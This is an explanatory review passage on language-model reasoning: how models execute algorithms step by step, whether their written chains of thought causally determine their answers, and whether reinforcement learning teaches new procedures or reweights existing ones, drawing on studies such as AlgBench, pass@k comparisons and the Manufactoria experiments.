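Occasional slips might explain the failures on larger towers, as with long parity strings. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time should solve a ten-disk puzzle without an error 36 percent of the time, and a twelve-disk puzzle less than 2 percent of the time. The shorter chains are harder to explain this way, because a model that followed the rule to the end would write more for a larger tower.

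In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple changes to strings of letters and write out each step. The chains often went wrong when the test used new combinations of changes, different lengths or a different prompt format. This suggests that the models had learned to reproduce patterns from their training chains instead of a general procedure. The result is limited evidence about large language models, whose training is far more varied. Some small networks have also generalized better. Feng and colleagues' networks handled longer inputs, and the loop in Cabannes and colleagues' network worked for a new task.

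### Named algorithms in AlgBench

*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later tested stronger models on over 3,000 problems, each requiring one of 27 algorithms. Experienced competitive programmers wrote original problems for the test, which reduces the chance that a model had seen the answers. The prompt told the model which algorithm to use, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of several sampled answers was correct.

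DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92 percent of the problems in the category that includes recursion and exhaustive search, and 69 percent of those that call for the best choice at each step or for similar local decisions. It solved 49 percent of those that require optimizing over the whole solution, mostly by dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping parts and stores the answer to each part for reuse. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89 percent in the first category to 43 percent in the last. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a broad class of dynamic programming algorithms in writing, so the low scores are not due to a limit on what the architecture can represent.

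Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes set up the right algorithm but abandoned it partway through to look for a better approach. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards solved problems without teaching the ideas behind algorithms, but they didn't test this by training models in different ways. They capped answers at 32,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long calculations. They also acknowledge that they can't precisely compare the difficulty of the categories.

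Larger models improved more in some categories than in others. Scores on local optimization more than doubled between the Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, while scores on global optimization rose only slightly. If larger models had acquired one general ability to execute any algorithm, we would expect a more even improvement, at least in the categories where the smaller models were far from perfect.

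The strongest models tested in AlgBench date from late 2025, and developers have released better ones since, so its scores, like those from the puzzle dispute, don't show that current models fail on the same problems.

### Whether the steps determine the answer

A model might reach an answer internally and then write a plausible derivation. To test whether GPT-4 needed the written letters, Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead. Its accuracy fell to roughly the level it had without any steps, so the text itself mattered for this task.

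He and colleagues got a similar result on problems from mathematics competitions with four open reasoning models. They let each model finish its chain, then replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain did.

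This shows that the models read their answers from the text, but not that they needed every step to produce those answers. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and reordering the sentences doesn't remove it. With only the first half of each chain, Qwen3-32B reached 33 percent accuracy on one competition, and 38 percent of those halves already contained the answer. Erasing a chain removes both the derivation and the result, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

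Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, instead measured when the model settles on its answer. They cut the chain off after k of its T tokens and recorded p_k, the probability the model then gave to the answer it had reached with the full chain. Their measure of causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) × [D(p₁, p_T) + D(p₂, p_T) + … + D(p_T, p_T)],

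where D measures the difference between two probabilities. CIR is near zero if the answer is already as likely at the start as at the end. A second measure tests whether another model's answer stays the same when it sees the chain without the question, after the researchers have removed the answer from the chain.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 reasoning tasks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards based only on the final answer. The causal importance of the written steps fell on 19 tasks, and 18 ended with a score below 0.1. A second measure fell on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer directly gave about the same accuracy as training it with written steps. On the others, training with written steps gave accuracy 18 percentage points higher on average. The model had apparently learned to solve some tasks in one pass while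 still writing chains that contributed little.

A low score doesn't always mean the reasoning is decorative, though. If a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking it, most terms in the average will be near zero even though the early steps were essential. The comparison with direct answers is more convincing because it doesn't have this problem.

Yu and colleagues also found ways to make the written steps affect the answer more. On eight tasks with low scores, they trained the model on 64 written explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Causal importance was about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without the explanations. Rewarding causal importance directly also raised it without reducing accuracy. All of these models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

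The two studies are compatible because they mostly used different kinds of tasks. If a model can find the answer in one pass, rewarding correct answers does not favor relying on the text. The model has to rely on the text for problems like long lists of A₅ rearrangements. He and colleagues also found that the largest of their four models solved the most problems without a chain on MATH-500, one of their sets of competition problems. A smaller model may therefore need written steps for a problem that a larger one can solve without them.

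### Moving the procedure back inside

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) trained models to stop writing their steps. They began with a model trained on full written solutions and gradually removed the steps from the training examples until the model had to answer directly. GPT-2 Small, which has little more than 100 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four-digit numbers.

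Training could in principle have reached the final model's weights without written steps, so the steps helped it find a method it otherwise missed. Minniti and colleagues similarly found that a transformer named numbers more accurately after learning to imitate another network's intermediate computations.

High accuracy doesn't show whether the network still performs the missing steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined a network that had learned four-digit multiplication by this method and found that its attention heads store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later, which resembles the written method. This is a possible route to consolidation, in which a network first writes out a procedure and later performs it internally with a circuit.

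The limits on a single pass still apply to such a network. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so Deng and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the theory. For A₅ rearrangements, He and colleagues' argument implies that no training method can make a fixed-depth network answer directly for lists of every length.

Some newer designs avoid written text by feeding an internal vector back into the network or by running the same layers several times. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of repetitions has the same limit. The network would have to repeat its computation more times as lists get longer, just as a model that writes its steps has to write more of them.

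## Reinforcement learning: new procedures or better selection among old ones

Deng and colleagues' models learned from complete written solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead, so it is less clear whether a higher score reflects a new procedure or more frequent use of an old one.

With verifiable rewards, each round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example 16.
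2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training algorithm compares the answers with one another. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each answer gets an advantage of (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).
4. Training changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

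If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If none are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

### What pass@k measures

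Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has 100 problems and a model solves each in 2 percent of its samples. Training then raises the success rate to 90 percent on 50 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 50.

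| Samples per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Training makes this model far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it halves the number of problems the model can solve within 256 attempts. If a model starts to solve problems that it used to fail in all 256 attempts, training has extended its practical reach.

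Neither result identifies a mechanism. Pass@256 could rise because the model learned one general procedure or because it learned fifty narrow rules.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions also trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of problems. It also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about pictures, where reinforcement learning usually started from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

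The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues also tracked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on competition problems. The table shows its results on 821 similar problems held out from training.

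| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about 5 points, so the model lost some problems, but far fewer than in the made-up example.

The trained models mostly solved problems that their starting models could already solve. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

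Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models solved. On grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

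The claim that training narrows a model's abilities has less support. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the 821 problems, three slightly raised pass@256. All six raised it on MATH-500, an easier set, though the base model's 96.2 percent left little room for improvement. These results are better evidence that training enabled the model to solve few new problems than that it always makes the model unable to solve some old ones.

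The runs were also short, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let the trained model overtake the base model. They found that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object to the choice of tasks. If a base model can already solve most problems within k attempts, reinforcement learning creates little incentive to learn anything new. An average over easy and hard problems can then hide a new skill that helps only on the hard ones. A better test would use problems that the base model almost never solves.

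### Starting from no correct answers

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu et al., 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles made of letters in a two-dimensional layout. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) argues that evidence for such gains often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which make it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. Such mixtures also make it hard to tell whether success on one kind of puzzle comes from transfer or from practice on similar problems.

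Sun and colleagues instead used one family of problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots, each carrying a strip of colored tape. The model has to write a program that accepts only certain tapes, such as those containing the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The program can remove a color from the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a color to the end. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and the problems, so neither could have been in the pretraining text.

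Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on this family of programming problems even with 128 attempts per problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no correct programs to reward and failed too. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model wrote a fully correct program in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. They switched to rewarding only fully correct programs, and the success rate stayed below 1 percent for around 450 more steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100 percent. The trained model solved the 100 test problems, which were not in its training set.

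The original model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each test problem. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.05 percent. Training therefore did much more here than in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where it made occasional successes common. But training still had something to build on, because partial credit could first strengthen whichever partial solutions the model already produced.

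Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, but it differs from the grokking in the modular-addition experiments, where the network memorized its training examples long before it generalized. The Manufactoria model failed almost all of its training problems during the plateau, so it had no memorized answers for a general procedure to replace.

The success rate can also rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. Each training step used 768 answers, so a step contains fewer than one correct answer on average at a success rate of 0.1 percent, and about 77 at 10 percent. Each improvement therefore gives the next step more correct answers to learn from, and this feedback alone could produce a long plateau followed by a steep rise.

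The recipe doesn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit never led to a fully correct program. Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but only some related problems helped. Practice on another pattern-matching family led to success, while practice on a family of similar difficulty that treated colors as binary digits did not.

Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it on basic versions of six kinds of problem, such as a rotating container or a container under gravity.

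| Test problems | Share solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic versions, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy versions, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Medium versions | 15–50% |
| Hard versions | below 10% |
| New combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | near zero |

The model could combine skills it had practiced separately, which a stored program for each kind of problem would not explain. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code because a program can merge separate modules. The model failed on new kinds of motion, so it had not learned a general method for simulating bouncing balls. It solved some of the basic problems before training, so this experiment doesn't show how far a skill learned from scratch transfers.

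### Composing known functions

Yuan and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They created 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16. If func_1 doubled every letter and func_2 reversed a string, func_2(func_1(ab)) would be bbaa.

They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function did by fine-tuning the model on correct worked solutions. They then hid the definitions and trained separate copies on some of the functions, either singly or in pairs. They tested the copies on functions left out of this second stage.

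| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

The model trained on pairs by reinforcement learning had therefore learned something about composition that applied to other functions and longer chains. But it was much less reliable on longer chains than it should have been if it repeated a single procedure at every step. If a model gets two functions right 64 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets each one right 80 percent of the time, so it should solve about 51 percent of chains of three and 41 percent of chains of four. Longer chains may produce harder strings, which could account for part of the shortfall.

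The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training only on compositions of string functions, the model solved 35 percent of Countdown problems at the third difficulty level, provided it had already learned the basic steps of Countdown. This is the best evidence here of transfer to a different task, because the two tasks share little besides the need to chain steps.

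Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates this skill or strengthens an existing one. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. The models improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Otherwise the training had no effect, even though the models could solve the problems separately.

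Llama had probably seen nested functions during pretraining, which might explain why it needed no such examples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and avoids the problem by controlling the pretraining too. Its models learned to rewrite expressions using a known set of basic rules. Before reinforcement learning, they solved no problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, they could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

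The study concludes that reinforcement learning first strengthened the basic rules and then built shorter, reusable procedures from them. This is a new ability by any practical standard. But consolidation also requires the model to stop relying on the old rules, and a procedure built from those rules may well keep using them.

Other studies also found that the choice of training problems matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

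*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into chains in which each problem required the answer to the one before. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent after training on pairs and 40 percent after training on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 and 58 percent. The models trained on single problems already solved many of the chains, so the gains could come from applying an existing skill more reliably.

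In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. Reinforcement learning improved results on puzzles with more numbers and on tree shapes absent from training, so the models had learned more than a list of templates. But they mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on trees that branch mainly to the right, such as 8 − (6 − (3 − 1)), even compared with other trees of the same depth. If the models used one procedure for every shape, their accuracy should not depend so much on which side the branches are on, although right-branching trees may be harder for a model that writes from left to right, because it has to write the 8 before working out the rest.

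### When to use a reasoning step

Other researchers have tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning by intervening in the base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) separates a reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from the decision to use it.

They grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity. For each category, they trained a vector, a pattern of activity that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its own. The base model then wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

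For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this steering closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, while changing only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For four distilled models, it closed 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues also tried choosing categories at random in two of the reinforcement-learning models. This closed only 20 to 28 percent of the gap, so the choice of step matters.

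The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 61 percent of the MATH-500 problems. With vectors based on a version trained by reinforcement learning, it solved 82 percent, while that version itself solved 96 percent. With vectors based on a distilled version, it solved only 66 percent, while the distilled version itself solved 97.5 percent.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which makes the conclusion more credible. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may not capture what distilled models learn well.

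The 76 percent average also combines higher results on easy problems with lower results on hard ones. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed about 90 percent of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49 to 60 percent on the two harder sets. The remaining gap could reflect new steps, or decisions too subtle for a handful of vectors to capture.

### Borrowing 4 percent of the tokens

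Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened in the text instead of the internal activity. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

In one experiment, a base model wrote the text except where it and its RL-trained version, given the same preceding text, preferred different next tokens. In those places, the trained model supplied the token. These made up only 4 percent of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 percent, an increase equal to about 90 percent of the gain from training.

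Some of the gain came from the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised pass@1 to 13.2 percent. The later choices added another 5.2 points. Fixed rules could not replace these choices. The trained model often used "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's answers at places chosen by fixed rules, pass@1 fell to 4.5 percent.

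The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 percent is roughly 250 tokens per answer, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary wording, such as how a sentence was phrased. Each borrowed token also changes the text that the base model continues from, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The trained model may need a lot of computation to choose the right token, so a small number of changed tokens could still reflect a large change inside the model.

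Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely answers more likely. They used a method that approximately samples whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This gave small gains on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on the AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than favor answers that were already likely. It could still be selecting among old procedures, because it selects answers for being correct, and a correct answer may have a low probability under the base model.

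The mixed model also complicates the use of pass@k. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. A trained model's pass@256 can therefore understate how many problems its choices help with, because the model also produces less varied answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

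Both interventions suggest that the base model can do most of the reasoning once something else makes certain choices for it. They don't show how the model carries out individual steps. It might check a result, for example, with one general procedure or with a different rule for each kind of mistake.

### GPT-6 Astra and unfamiliar games

The most capable models now do well on tasks designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test setup and 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

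If the test games were absent from training, Astra could not have relied on stored solutions to them. Its behavior is therefore much broader than Sun and colleagues' model, which failed when the balls moved in a new way. But the two scores come from the same model, so the difference between them reflects the software around the network, not a change in its weights. Reinforcement learning's contribution can't be determined from these scores because there is no score for Astra without it.

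A player could succeed at such games with one general procedure, such as listing possible rules, choosing the action that best distinguishes them and discarding the rules that fail. Another player could use many narrower habits, such as trying every control once, moving towards objects that stand out and avoiding whatever ended the last attempt. With enough habits and a good way of choosing among them, the second player might score as well as the first on hundreds of games. Telling the two apart would take ablation experiments like those on smaller networks.
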